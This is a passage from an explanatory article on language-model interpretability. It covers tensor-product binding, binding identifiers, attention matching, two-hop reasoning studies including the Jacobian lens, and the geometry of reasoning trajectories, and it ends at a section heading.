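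The reconstructions of these varied sentences were often much better from the approximation than from the real activation. McCoy and colleagues take this as a sign that the model has a tensor product structure plus noise, and that the approximation removes the noise. The improvement could also come from the encoder, which receives the actual sentence and so can restore information that the model's own activation has partly lost. The result shows that the transformer relies on this structure when it is available, but not how much of it the model retains.

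A separately trained transformer also reveals little about how the language model uses its own activations. McCoy and colleagues therefore replaced gpt-oss-20b's activations for the whole variable part of the prompt, in every layer. The tasks were arithmetic, syllogisms, short Python programs and changes to a sentence's grammar. They report that the model's behavior stayed largely the same. When they also edited the structure by moving "clever" from the subject's role to the object's in "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", the model behaved as if it had read "the doctor helped the clever lawyer".

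All these experiments use structures that the researchers specified in advance, whereas ordinary text has no agreed list of roles. Zhang and McCoy's sequences always have six numbers, and their sentences always have the same form. McCoy and colleagues vary the grammar, but a program still assigns each word its role. They also acknowledge that a rich set of roles can imitate a simpler one, so a successful fit does not show which roles the model itself uses.

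### Analogies and probes from the same formula

If the formula is right, it should explain why simpler methods work. For example, it predicts that replacing one filler with another in the same role always shifts the activation by the same vector. Suppose the middle number of a sequence changes from 1 to 5. All the other pairs cancel, and the difference between the two activations is

W((f₅ − f₁) ⊗ r_middle)

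whatever the other numbers are. It follows that ⟨2 1 7⟩ − ⟨3 1 0⟩ + ⟨3 5 0⟩ should equal ⟨2 5 7⟩, where the brackets stand for the activation of each sequence.

Zhang and McCoy found that in the small networks, the nearest match for analogies like this one was the correct sequence 99.2 percent of the time. They allowed the input sequences as possible answers, which avoids the flaw in the older tests on word embeddings. In ModernBERT, a text-embedding model, the offsets for the same change of subject in different sentences had an average cosine similarity of 0.89. The encoder's predicted offsets had a cosine similarity of 0.94 with the real ones.

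On this account, a linear probe for the subject of a sentence approximately undoes W, unbinds the subject role and compares the result with each filler vector. These steps are all linear and combine into a single set of weights, so Zhang and McCoy could build probes from the encoder instead of training them. For Qwen3-8B, the built probe identified the object of a sentence with 98.3 percent accuracy, compared with 99.9 percent for a trained probe. The largest gap in the sentence experiments was for ModernBERT, where the built probe identified the subject with 89.6 percent accuracy and the trained probe with 99.3 percent. Since all the built probes share one set of filler vectors, their success is evidence that the model represents an occupation in a similar way in both roles.

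The failures are informative too. In one type of recurrent network that had learned to reverse sequences, a trained probe identified the first number only 58.7 percent of the time and the built probe 57.3 percent, although the network itself reversed every test sequence correctly. The information was there, but not in a subspace that a linear probe could isolate. Some overlap between roles, as in the onion code, would produce this pattern. (Poor training could explain part of it, since in another network the built probe beat the trained one by ten points.)

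Zhang and McCoy also used the encoder to predict how an activation changes when one subject replaces another. In all three language models, patches built from these predictions had nearly the same effect on the output as ordinary activation patches, with correlations above 0.999 across layers and token positions. This links the structure to the models' behavior, at least for sentences of this one form.

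### Syntax trees and binding IDs

The idea that structure has its own subspace was already common in research on language models. In 2019, John Hewitt and Christopher Manning published the structural probe, a method of looking for a sentence's grammatical tree in the activations of its words. The probe is a linear map chosen to make the squared distance between two words' mapped activations as close as possible to their distance in the tree, which is the number of grammatical links on the path between them.

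The structural probe uses squared distance so that the links between two words add up. In "the chef sees", one link joins "the" to "chef" and another joins "chef" to "sees". If each link is a step of length 1 and the steps are at right angles, Pythagoras's theorem gives a squared distance of 1 + 1 = 2 between "the" and "sees", which matches the two links between them. A tree with many branches can fit in this way as long as each link has its own direction. The probe thus treats syntax as distances within a subspace, with no list of roles. Its results don't conflict with McCoy and colleagues' finding that periods favor word order, because the probe compares the activations of separate words, while the period's single activation has to summarize all of them.

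Spreading information over separate words also permits a simpler kind of binding, which Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt described in 2023 as binding IDs. Li and Webb (2026) explain in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* that a model reading "Alice friendly Bob tall" adds one identifying vector to the activations for "Alice" and "friendly" and a different one to those for "Bob" and "tall". When asked about Bob, the model looks up his identifier and retrieves the attribute with the same identifier. The identifier contains no information about Bob, and the model can use it for someone else in the next text.

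Binding IDs need only addition because the parts stay in separate token activations, each holding one item and one identifier. If the model summed all four activations into a single vector, the total would be the same whether Bob was tall or friendly. The tensor product solves this problem, so it can pack a whole structure into one activation.

In 2024, Dai and colleagues found an identifier that records the order in which items appear, and that changing it changes which attribute the model retrieves (recounted in Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2026, *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*). In 2025, Yoav Gur-Arieh and colleagues reported that models use a mixture of mechanisms, some based on position and others on the words themselves. Most of this research used very short texts, in which each entity had a single attribute.

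### A grid of people and relations

Dai and colleagues extended the idea to texts with several facts about each entity. In one of their examples, Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin. Each city has an entity index and a relation index, numbered in order of appearance. Austin's indices are (2, 1) because it belongs to the second person and the first relation, and Berlin's are (2, 2).

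The researchers took the activations of the attribute words at layer 15 of Llama 3 8B and used a form of linear regression to find the directions that best predict the two indices. Two to five directions were enough to predict them almost perfectly. The activations formed a rough grid when plotted on the best two directions, with the entity index increasing along one and the relation index along the other. The researchers found similar grids in Qwen3-8B and in five subject areas.

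To test whether the model uses the grid, Dai and colleagues asked questions by analogy, such as "given like Sean to Perm, Jose to?", because the model could have answered a direct question about where Jose now lives by searching the text for the matching phrase. They moved the activation for "Berlin" to many points across the plane. The score for "Berlin" was highest when the activation was in its own cell of the grid and fell smoothly outside it. Pushing activations along the grid's directions sharply reduced accuracy, while pushing them along random directions had little or no effect.

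One proposal is that the model takes the relation index from "Perm" and the entity index from "Jose", combines them into the address (2, 2), and retrieves the word stored there. Consistent with this, raising the relation index of the example answer by one lowered the score of the original answer and raised the score of the answer at the new address.

Each address in the grid is the sum of a step along one direction and a step along another. Like binding IDs, the grid works only because each word has a single address. If an activation stored two addresses as a sum, the pair (1, 1) and (2, 2) would be indistinguishable from the pair (1, 2) and (2, 1), because both add up to (3, 3).

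Random directions are a weak control, because in a space of thousands of dimensions they miss almost everything the model uses. The steering results are stronger evidence, because they let researchers predict which wrong answer the model will give. But the researchers fitted the plane to indices they had defined by order of appearance, and a model could be tracking something else that rises with those indices. Methods that search for a subspace by its effect on the output avoid this problem but can fail in other ways.

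### What attention matches

If a model retrieves an attribute by its identifier, some attention head has to compare the identifier in the question with those in the text. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) looked for this comparison in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 4B. They gave the models a list of nine objects in nine lettered boxes, such as a hat in box O and jam in box Z, and asked which box held a particular object. If the question is about the jam, a head can find the right box by its place in the list, since the jam and box Z are both in the second pair, or by the word "jam" itself.

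A head's attention score is a single number, so it doesn't show why a query and a key match. To separate the reasons, the researchers compared keys that match the query in one respect with keys that don't, keeping everything else the same. Suppose that queries and keys have two coordinates, one for order and one for the word, each either 1 or −1. A query is (z, w), a key with the same order is (z, y), and a key with a different order is (−z, y). The tensor product of the query with each key multiplies every number in the query by every number in the key, giving a matrix. The difference between the two matrices has rows (2z², 0) and (2zw, 0). Over many prompts, z² averages 1 and zw averages 0, so the average difference has rows (2, 0) and (0, 0). Only the order coordinate remains, and the matrix has rank 1, meaning that one direction in the queries and one in the keys account for all of it.

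In the language models, the matrix for order usually had rank 2 or 3, and the matrix for the word had rank 9 or 10. The ranks did not seem to depend on how many objects the prompts contained. A rank of at least 2 for order makes sense, because if nine positions lay on a straight line, a query could pick out only the first or the last. The line-length counts in Gurnee and colleagues' study lay on a curve for the same reason.

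Lee, Belinkov and colleagues then swapped the order component of the correct box's key with that of another box, and part of the head's attention moved to the other box. Swapping the word component also moved part of it, and swapping both moved most of it. Swaps in random subspaces of the same size had almost no effect. The order component even worked for objects absent from the questions used to find it. These results support Gur-Arieh and colleagues' view that models combine several mechanisms, two of which have separate, small subspaces within the same heads here.

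In attention heads that pick out items of a requested kind from a list, the method found one direction for each of five categories, such as fruits and vehicles. Swapping components within this five-dimensional subspace moved much, but not all, of the attention from one category to another, so some of the match depends on features that the method didn't isolate. The researchers also warn that the method finds only the features that the comparison is designed to isolate. In a small artificial task with too few dimensions, two features were in superposition, and the method no longer recovered the right number of dimensions for each.

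Attention heads can also help locate ordinary concept directions. In 2025, Sheridan Feucht and two co-authors studied heads in Llama-2-7B that copy a word's meaning and others that copy its exact tokens. When they transformed activations with the weights of the meaning-copying heads, analogies such as Athens − Greece + China ≈ Beijing succeeded more often than with the raw activations. The weights of the token-copying heads similarly improved analogies between word forms, such as coding − code + dance ≈ dancing. An analogy can thus fail in the full space because unrelated information obscures the offset, even if the offset is consistent within the right subspace. This is another reason not to draw strong conclusions from the low scores of vector arithmetic on large test sets.

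### When small networks learn to bind

None of these studies shows why a model would learn to bind through identifiers or roles instead of memorizing combinations. Li and Webb trained small networks from scratch to find out. In one task, the network received three arbitrary tokens in an ABA or ABB pattern, followed by the first two tokens of another example, and had to supply the third token to match the pattern.

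They estimated a vector for each role by averaging the activations at the third token over many prompts. Then they subtracted the average for one pattern, added the average for the other, and measured how often the network's answer switched to the one the other pattern required, which they call the flip rate. With two patterns, the flip rate was close to 100 percent for vocabularies of 500 tokens or more, but 5 percent for 100 tokens, even though the networks answered new prompts correctly. With 100 tokens and ten patterns, it rose to 95 percent. A network can therefore solve the task without roles when its training data has little variety. Some of these networks acquired roles after much longer training.

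The other task was binding in its simplest form: given a sequence such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", the network had to answer "tall". The corresponding flip rate was 23 percent with a vocabulary of 5 tokens and close to 100 percent with the larger ones. It fell to 44 percent when each token appeared during training only as an entity or only as an attribute. A network of MLP layers without attention also reached 100 percent, so identifiers do not depend on the transformer's architecture. The networks were small and each was trained on a single task, and Li and Webb note that these networks developed only some of the mechanisms that earlier work had found in large models.

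### One more direction for each pair?

Someone who holds that every concept is a direction can accept most of this evidence and still reject tensor products. "Chef as subject" and "chef as object" could be two concepts with unrelated directions. McCoy and colleagues consider this unlikely because a model would have to learn a separate concept for every combination of word and position.

Learning a separate direction for every word-role pair is harder than finding room for them all. With 50,000 words and 20 roles there would be a million pairs, though only a few occur in any one sentence, and under the random-direction construction described earlier, going from 50,000 concepts to a million requires only about 28 percent more dimensions. But a model with unrelated directions would need examples of every word in every role, and it couldn't interpret a rare word as an object if the word had appeared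 in training only as a subject.

The encoders' accuracy does not settle the question either. Zhang and McCoy gave the encoder more numbers per filler than there were fillers, and more numbers per role than there were roles. The products for different pairs can then all be linearly independent, which lets W map each one to any vector. The encoder could therefore have reached 99.97 percent even if the network's directions for different pairs were unrelated. Their comparison with sparse autoencoders also leaves the question open. In all six models, autoencoders with a separate learned feature for each of the 159 pairs reconstructed the sentence activations slightly better than autoencoders built from the tensor product. Zhang and McCoy suggest this is because the learned features can vary in strength, while the encoder treats a pair as either present or absent.

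Pairs the encoder has never seen provide a better test. If the directions are unrelated, nothing the encoder learns about "2 in second place" can help it predict "2 in first place". Zhang and McCoy left one number out of each position during the encoder's training, then tested it on sequences containing at least one of the missing pairs. Substitution accuracy was at least 99.9 percent for sequences without missing pairs. The table shows the results for those containing missing pairs.

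| Type of recurrent network | Copying | Reversing |
|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network | 100% | 100% |
| LSTM | 96.3% | 94.6% |
| GRU | 82.3% | 91.0% |

(LSTMs and GRUs are recurrent networks with added components that control what they keep in memory.) In a similar test on the three text-embedding models, the researchers left seven occupations out of the training sentences as subjects and seven others as objects. The average R² was 0.95 for sentences with an occupation in a left-out role, compared with 0.97 for the rest. McCoy and colleagues report similar success with "scientist" as a subject, after training on sentences where it was never the subject.

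These results are hard to explain if each pair has an unrelated direction. However, they measure how well the encoder predicts the networks' activations. The networks had seen all the pairs in training, so the results don't show whether the networks can handle new combinations. The drop to 82.3 percent is also compatible with a mixture, in which the filler and the role determine most of a pair's vector but part of it is specific to the pair.

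## Reasoning as a path through the layers

Some questions depend on a fact that appears in neither the question nor the answer. To complete "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", a model has to produce "Austin", and the obvious way to do that is to identify the state as Texas first. Researchers call this a two-hop question. The first hop goes from Dallas to Texas and the second from Texas to Austin, with Texas as the "bridge entity". If the model doesn't write out the intermediate step, both hops have to happen between the embedding and the last layer.

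A model that correctly names Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas may not have first identified Texas and then looked up its capital. Dallas and Austin often occur in the same texts, so the model could have learned a direct association. It could also work out in parallel that the answer is related to Texas and that it is a capital, in which case Austin would be the best match for the sum of the two directions. Only the two-hop route, from Dallas to Texas to Austin, requires one result before the next. If the model takes this route, Texas should appear in the activations before Austin, and replacing Texas with another state at that point should change the answer to that state's capital.

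### Hopping too late

In 2024, Sohee Yang and colleagues tested LLaMA-2 models on about 45,000 questions such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". They read the middle layers with the logit lens, which multiplies an activation by the unembedding matrix as if it came from the last layer. For the first hop, they checked whether an indirect mention of Stevie Wonder raised the score of his name. For the second, they checked whether raising that score further brought the answer closer to the model's answer when the prompt names him. For some types of question, more than 80 percent of prompts showed signs of both hops. On average, the evidence was strong for the first hop and moderate for the second, and only the first improved with model size.

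Eden Biran and colleagues (2024) proposed a reason for the weak second hop. They found that models identify the bridge entity in early layers, at the end of its description, and answer the question in later layers. A model's facts are stored in its weights, and each layer has different weights. If the model identifies Texas at layer 20 but the MLP that could supply Austin is at layer 15, the computation has already passed the MLP it needs for the second hop.

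To test this, they copied an activation from a later layer back into an earlier one and let the model continue from there. For up to 66 percent of the questions a model had answered wrongly, at least one such copy produced the right answer. This is a generous count, because it includes every question for which any of many pairs of layers worked. Still, it suggests that the model sometimes fails because it retrieves information too late in the layers, not because it lacks the knowledge.

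### Swapping Texas for California

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced the Dallas question in more detail. They replaced the MLPs of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a network of sparse features, similar to those of a sparse autoencoder. With the attention weights held fixed, each feature's effect on later features is linear, so they could calculate how much each feature contributed to later ones on this prompt. They showed the largest contributions in a diagram called an attribution graph.

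In the graph for Dallas, features for the city activated features for Texas, while the word "capital" activated features that promote the name of some capital. Both groups then helped activate features that promote "Austin". A direct connection from Dallas to Austin existed alongside this two-hop route.

The researchers then replaced the Texas features with California features recorded on a similar question about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". Features for Georgia gave "Atlanta", and features for the Byzantine Empire gave "Constantinople". A direct association between Dallas and Austin can't explain these answers, but the parallel account can, since the direction for California plus the direction for capitals would also favor Sacramento. The researchers estimated that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

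### Relations as maps

One way to describe a hop is as an affine map from the subject's vector to the answer's, f(v) = Wv + b, like the maps that worked for capitals but not for chief executives. The Jacobian lens builds on the method researchers use to estimate these maps.

The method takes W from the model's Jacobian, a table of slopes showing how much each output number changes when each input number changes slightly. For a function of one number, the Jacobian is the slope. At s = 3, the function s² has value 9 and slope 6, so near that point it is approximately 9 + 6(s − 3), or 6s − 9. At s = 3.1 the approximation gives 9.6 instead of 9.61, but at s = 6 it gives 27 instead of 36.

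*Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) explains the method with the example of Miles Davis playing the trumpet. The researcher computes how steeply the final-layer activation for the instrument changes with the musician's middle-layer activation, averages these slopes over several musicians, and tests the resulting map on others. *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (2025) defines the map's "faithfulness" as the share of subjects for which its top-ranked token is correct.

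*Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (2023) reports that such maps consistently beat random guessing and predicted the model's behavior on most relations. They did badly at linking companies to their chief executives and tools to the tasks they perform. The maps needed both W and b, because an offset alone, like the one from king to queen, did much worse. This counts against the idea that a relation is just a direction to add.

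The difference between an offset and a map matters for reasoning because offsets have no order. Adding b₁ and then b₂ gives the same vector as adding b₂ and then b₁. Two affine maps in a row give

W₂(W₁v + b₁) + b₂ = W₂W₁v + W₂b₁ + b₂

and here the order usually does matter. Suppose "state of" turns a vector by 90 degrees and "capital of" doubles its first coordinate. Starting from (1, 0), the state followed by the capital gives (0, 1), while the capital followed by the state gives (0, 2).

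The formula also shows that two affine maps in a row are equivalent to a single affine map. If both hops were affine, a model could in principle go from Dallas to Austin in one step without representing Texas, so finding Texas in the middle layers is informative.

### Knowing both facts and still failing

The relation maps don't chain easily, because each starts from a middle-layer activation and ends at the final layer. The first map outputs Texas in the form the model uses to predict the next word, but the second hop requires the form it uses for a subject.

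*Feature Resemblance* (2026) proves that this mismatch can make two-hop reasoning fail in a simplified model. Even after fitting the first-hop and second-hop facts, the model could answer two-hop questions only if its training also included "identity bridges", examples that map the bridge entity to itself. These make the vector for Texas as an output resemble the vector for Texas as an input, and the model then answers two-hop questions perfectly. The theorem applies only to the paper's stylized data and training procedure. Ordinary text may already supply something like identity bridges, since it uses the same names as subjects and as answers.

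*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) used the logit lens to find where a trained model moves from the first hop to the second. By layer 5, the bridge entity had a high probability at the position of the first relation. The paper treats layer 5 as the transition between the hops and the activation there as the model's hidden representation of the bridge entity.

Two-hop questions are harder still when the facts are in the prompt instead of the weights. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested this with seven short sentences. Three gave people's birth years, three said that someone was born in the same year as one of those people, and the last asked for a birth year that the model could find only by following such a link. Guessing among the three years would be right 33.3 percent of the time, and no model with 8 billion parameters reliably did better, even after training on a trillion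 tokens. When the prompt had no unrelated text, the 8-billion-parameter transformers were the only models that scored more than 5 points from 33.3 percent. The result was the same with different wordings, answer formats and subjects.

Larger commercial models do much better at recalling two linked facts from their weights. Anthropic's main test model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored close to 100 percent on one set of such questions. The two results are compatible, and they show that a model's success with capitals and states is weak evidence that it can follow any two links in a row.

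### The Jacobian lens

The logit lens works poorly in early layers, which represent concepts in different coordinates from the last layer. In July 2026, Wes Gurnee, who had led the study of line lengths, and colleagues at Anthropic introduced a correction called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It uses the same averaged slopes as the relation maps, but for the whole remaining network instead of one relation:

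J_ℓ = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

Here h(ℓ, t) is the activation at layer ℓ and position t, and h(final, t′) is the final-layer activation at the same position or a later one. The average covers all such pairs of positions in 1,000 prompts. To read an activation h, the researchers compute

lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h))

where W_U is the unembedding matrix, norm is the model's usual rescaling and softmax turns scores into probabilities. The top of the resulting list contains the words that the activation would, on average, make the model more likely to say, now or later. Each row of W_U J_ℓ is a direction linked to one token, called a J-lens vector.

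Averaging over many contexts separates a concept from its use in a particular prompt. In the Dallas question, a small push toward Texas makes the model more likely to say "Austin". In most texts, the same push mainly makes the model more likely to say "Texas" at some point, and only that effect remains after averaging.

According to *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026), the Jacobians in the average are large for only a few pairs of positions, mainly those in which a position affects its own output and those that involve a few special positions in the text. The paper treats the rest as noise and proposes leaving it out. Because a position's effect on its own output weighs heavily in the average, a word near the top of the lens may be the next word of the output rather than a step in reasoning, so the lens needs to be combined with interventions.

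### Why the J-space is not a subspace

Gurnee and colleagues call the set of activations that a few J-lens vectors can build the J-space. Each point in it has the form

c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + c_k v_k

where the v's are any k of the J-lens vectors, the c's are zero or positive, and k is usually no more than 25. Despite its name, the J-space is not a linear subspace, as Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, also point out. There are more tokens in the vocabulary than dimensions in an activation, so the J-lens vectors may together span the entire activation space. The J-space is smaller only because its sums must be sparse and nonnegative.

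The three directions at 120 degrees from the example of superposition show how the J-space differs from a linear subspace. They span the plane, but if k is 1, only points on three rays from the origin belong to the set. Adding points from two different rays gives a point on none of them, and so does reversing the sign of a point. A linear subspace always contains the results of both operations. With k = 25, the J-space is a very large collection of cones, one for each choice of 25 tokens.

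In the relevant layers, which lie between about 38 and 92 percent of the way through the network, an activation typically has about 25 J-lens vectors active above chance. The J-space part accounts for at most 10 percent of the variance in activations.

### Swapping the middle step

To swap one concept for another, Gurnee and colleagues calculate the activation's coordinates along the two J-lens vectors and exchange them. If an activation had coordinates of 3 for "spider" and 0.5 for "ant", they would become 0.5 and 3. The part of the activation orthogonal to both vectors stays the same. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", swapping "spider" for "ant" changed Claude's answer from 8 to 6, although neither animal appears in the prompt.

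On 50 two-hop questions, replacing the bridge entity with a random alternative of the same kind made the model's top answer match the replacement 54 percent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

A simpler explanation is that the vector for "ant" already contains some of the vector for "6", which would make a second hop unnecessary. To test this, the researchers compared swapping the bridge entity with swapping the answers directly. If both swaps worked for the same reason, they should take effect at the same depth. In Sonnet 4.5, the bridge entity swap took effect about 17 percent earlier. This is the most direct evidence that the model represents Texas before Austin, and it is also evidence against the parallel account.

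Another test started from a representation of the bridge entity that didn't depend on the lens. For each of 90 questions, the researchers averaged activations over other prompts that implied the same entity and subtracted the average for all entities. They split the resulting vector into a J-space part, which held 10 to 15 percent of its variance, and a remainder.

| What the researchers swapped | Answer followed the swap |
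|---|---|
| J-lens vectors for the two entities | 60% |
| J-space part of the averaged vector | 61% |
| The rest of the averaged vector | 28% |
| The rest, with J-space coordinates held at their original values | 6% |

The small J-space part thus has most of the effect on the answer. The last row suggests that the rest affects the answer mainly by changing the J-space in later layers.

Arithmetic gives a longer chain. For "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the lens on Opus 4.5 ranked 21 as the top result about 71 percent of the way through the network, 42 about eight percentage points later, and 49 only in the final layers. Activation patching showed that these values affected the answer at the same depths. The values appear in the order the calculation requires, but Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind points out in the external commentary that the researchers sampled only some of the layers, so the steps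 may be less distinct than they look.

If later layers use the middle step as an input, the same swap should work for many different second hops. Gurnee and colleagues replaced France with China in questions about the country's capital, language and continent, and made similar swaps with months, animals and numbers. The answer changed to match the swap in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Countries worked best and number words worst. The failures were concentrated among concepts whose J-lens vectors were only weakly active before the swap. The model may represent these concepts in other directions, since the lens has vectors only for single tokens.

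*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) extends the method to concepts whose names take several tokens. In five models, swapping one such concept for another promoted the matching answer in 28 to 61 percent of trials. Removing the old concept without adding the new one did so in only 4 to 5 percent, so the effect isn't just from disrupting the original answer. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) tested models that take images on 40 questions, each of which showed a country's flag and required the model to work out that country's capital to reach the answer. Replacing only the country concept could redirect the final answer, and replacing the capital as well gave better control. The researchers excluded the words of the final answer from the directions they used, which makes it less likely that the replacement inserted the answer directly.

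### What survives without the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues also suppressed the J-space as a whole. At each position, they found the ten most active J-lens vectors and removed the activation's projection onto them, in a narrow, medium or wide band of layers. They spared any token among the model's ten most likely outputs to avoid erasing the answer itself.

Suppression over the wide band reduced accuracy on two-hop questions almost to zero. Sonnet 4.5 kept most of its performance on multiple-choice questions, sentiment, grammaticality, finding the odd one out and extracting answers from a passage. It fell well below the smaller Haiku 4.5 on analogies, summaries, translation, sonnets, decoding a simple cipher and open trivia questions. Accuracy on mathematical word problems fell much less when the model could write out its steps, since its activations no longer had to hold the steps it had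 written.

The paper describes the abilities that survive the removal of J-lens vectors as automatic and those that fail as flexible. But open trivia questions often need only one fact, while some multiple-choice questions need several steps. The tasks also differ in the kind of answer they require. The model picks an answer from a few options or from the text in the tasks that survived, but has to produce new words in those that failed. Since J-lens vectors are by construction the directions that lead to words, removing them might damage word production in general, even if the most likely outputs are spared.

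The swaps are better evidence of a division, because they change only one concept. The researchers asked the model about a Spanish passage and swapped the concept of Spanish for that of French at the question's tokens. When asked to name a famous author in the passage's language, the model answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. Yet it continued the passage in Spanish and still detected when a French sentence interrupted the text. The pattern was similar across eight passages.

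Line lengths connect these results to the curved representations. When Sonnet 4.5 only had to continue a text of fixed width, no numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties did not move the line break. When the model was asked how many characters a line had, numbers appeared and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65. A model can therefore represent one quantity in two ways, and finding the curve or the direction is not enough to predict which one it will use for a given task.

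### Replications on open models

Nanda and two collaborators repeated several of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, and reported that the core claims held. But on two-hop questions, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the bridge entity, which removes the main evidence that the steps happen in order. Nanda suspects the questions were too easy. Pairs such as France and Paris may differ by a simple offset, so the model could add "France" and "capital" in parallel. The arithmetic result and an experiment on planning rhymes also failed to replicate. Nanda says the cause could be a weaker model or an error in the replication.

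Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, used the same Qwen model as a baseline. For the prompt "The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is", where the bridge entity is Italy, they used an averaged Jacobian to map a middle-layer activation 39 layers forward. The result matched the model's actual next-word prediction only 2 percent of the time, but Italy still ranked first. The lens can therefore approximate a single concept well even though it approximates the whole network badly.

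Wang and Reid mainly studied models that run the same layers repeatedly. This should help with hopping too late, because a layer that holds the second fact runs again. Ouro-2.6B, for example, runs its 48 layers four times. Italy was present in both the second and third loops, but a linear map from one to the other lost it. They explain that training pushes each loop to end in a state that the output layer can read, and the next loop then re-encodes the content nonlinearly. An intervention therefore had to continue through every remaining loop, or the model would reconstruct the original concept.

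### Directions in sequence

The loops illustrate how the direction view and the path view can both be right about the same computation. At any one layer, the bridge entity may be a direction that a researcher can read and swap. The step from one entity to the next depends on the layers in between, whose effect need not be linear. The steps are then linked by the order in which the model computes them. The evidence for that order is good for Claude, since swapping the bridge entity affects the answer only if the swap comes early enough, but it is weak for Qwen. The experiments concern a few concepts that become active in turn, so they provide no evidence that the activations follow a smooth curve or that the shape of their path matters.

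A list of active concepts can't represent every kind of dependence between them. To compare the capitals of the states containing Dallas and Oakland, for example, a model would need to keep track of which capital belongs to which state. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that their lens shows which concepts are present but not how they are bound together.

*A Bag of Concepts* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with sentences that differ only in who did something to whom. In Qwen3.6-27B and two Gemma models, a linear probe on the full activation identified the roles almost perfectly. A probe on the J-space part did worse than one on a random subspace of the same rank. Removing the ten most active J-lens directions specifically harmed binding in only one model, Gemma-3-27B-IT. The words for the steps may therefore be in the J-space, while most of the information about which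 word belongs with which is elsewhere in the activation, perhaps in role subspaces or binding identifiers.

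## Reasoning as a path through written steps

A model that writes out its intermediate results doesn't have to fit all its reasoning into one pass through the layers. In *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chun, Polo and Chung (2026) gave Ministral 3 8B, an open reasoning model, true-or-false expressions with 31 nested operations. The model got 99 percent right when it wrote out every step and 59 percent when it had to answer at once. Guessing would get 50 percent.

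The activations from successive steps form a path across tokens. Several groups have measured the shape of such paths and argue that it reflects the logic of an argument or predicts whether the answer will be correct. But any text produces a path, including a shopping list, so it is hard to tell how much of the shape comes from reasoning.

### Position, velocity and curvature

Let y(1), y(2), y(3) and so on be the activations for successive steps. Each one is a position. The velocity is the change from one step to the next:

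v(t) = y(t+1) − y(t)

Curvature measures how sharply the path turns and needs three points. Menger curvature is 1 divided by the radius of the circle that passes through them, which works out as

κ(t) = 2 sin θ / ‖y(t+1) − y(t−1)‖

Here θ is the angle between the velocity into y(t) and the velocity out of it, and the double bars stand for length.

A path through the points (0, 0), (3, 0) and (3, 4) has velocities (3, 0) and (0, 4). These are at right angles, so sin θ is 1. The first and last points are 5 apart, so the curvature is 2/5, or 0.4. Doubling all the coordinates halves the curvature without changing the angle, so the measure depends on the size of the steps as well as the turn. Some studies use only the cosine between successive velocities, which is 0 here and negative when a path turns by more than 90 degrees.

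A second text could make the same moves from a different starting point, with positions (0, 10), (3, 10) and (3, 14). It would have the same velocities and curvature as the first, although the cosine between the two texts' middle positions is only 0.29. If a property of a text, such as its language, adds the same vector to every step, that vector changes the positions but cancels out of the velocities and curvature.

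### One argument in many topics and languages

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Reasoning*, used these measures to separate the logic of an argument from its subject matter. They had OpenAI's GPT-5 write 30 symbolic arguments of 8 to 16 steps using natural deduction, a system of rules for deriving one statement from others. For example, "B" follows from "if A then B" and "A". GPT-5 then rewrote the arguments for 20 topics in English, Chinese, German and Japanese, bringing the total to 2,430 texts. The first step of one argument links moist air to thunderclouds in the weather version, and a firm's earnings to its ability to pay interest in the finance version.

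The researchers ran the texts through six Qwen and Llama models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. For each step, they averaged the last layer's activations over the step's tokens, with all earlier steps included in the context. They then compared texts that shared their logic, topic or language. The table shows the average cosine similarities for position and velocity, and the correlations for curvature, in Qwen3 0.6B.

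| What the texts share | Position | Velocity | Curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.53 |
| Topic | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Language | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Logic, with the steps shuffled | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The position of a path through the model's activations depends mostly on language, while its velocity and curvature depend on logic. The other models gave similar results, with curvature correlations of 0.46 to 0.58 for texts with the same logic. Zhou and colleagues conclude that logic controls the path's velocity. They see this as evidence against the "stochastic parrot" view, which holds that models trained to predict text learn only the surface patterns of language.

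Part of the result follows from simple arithmetic, as in the example of the two texts. The larger problem is that texts with the same logic also share sentence forms. "A implies B" becomes an "if … then" sentence in every version. Later steps often cite earlier ones by number, so the weather and finance versions both contain "[1]" and "[5]" at the same step, in English and in German. A model that represented only these surface features could also produce matching velocities and turns.

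Shuffling the steps moves the sentence forms along with the logic, so it can't separate their effects. If each text got its own random order, neither would line up across texts. Shuffling all versions of an argument in the same way would be a more informative control, because it would break the deduction but keep the sentence forms aligned. Position in the text is easier to rule out as the whole explanation, because texts with the same topic but different logic also pass through steps 1, 2 and 3, yet their velocities have an average cosine of only 0.07.

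Zhou and colleagues also propose that the activations are samples from a smooth underlying curve. One can draw a smooth curve through any finite list of distinct points, so the proposal is more a way of describing the data than a finding. They acknowledge that nobody can strictly verify it, because there are no infinitely small steps between words. Their models read arguments but didn't write any, so the study can't link the shape of a path to the accuracy of an answer.

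### A region for each step

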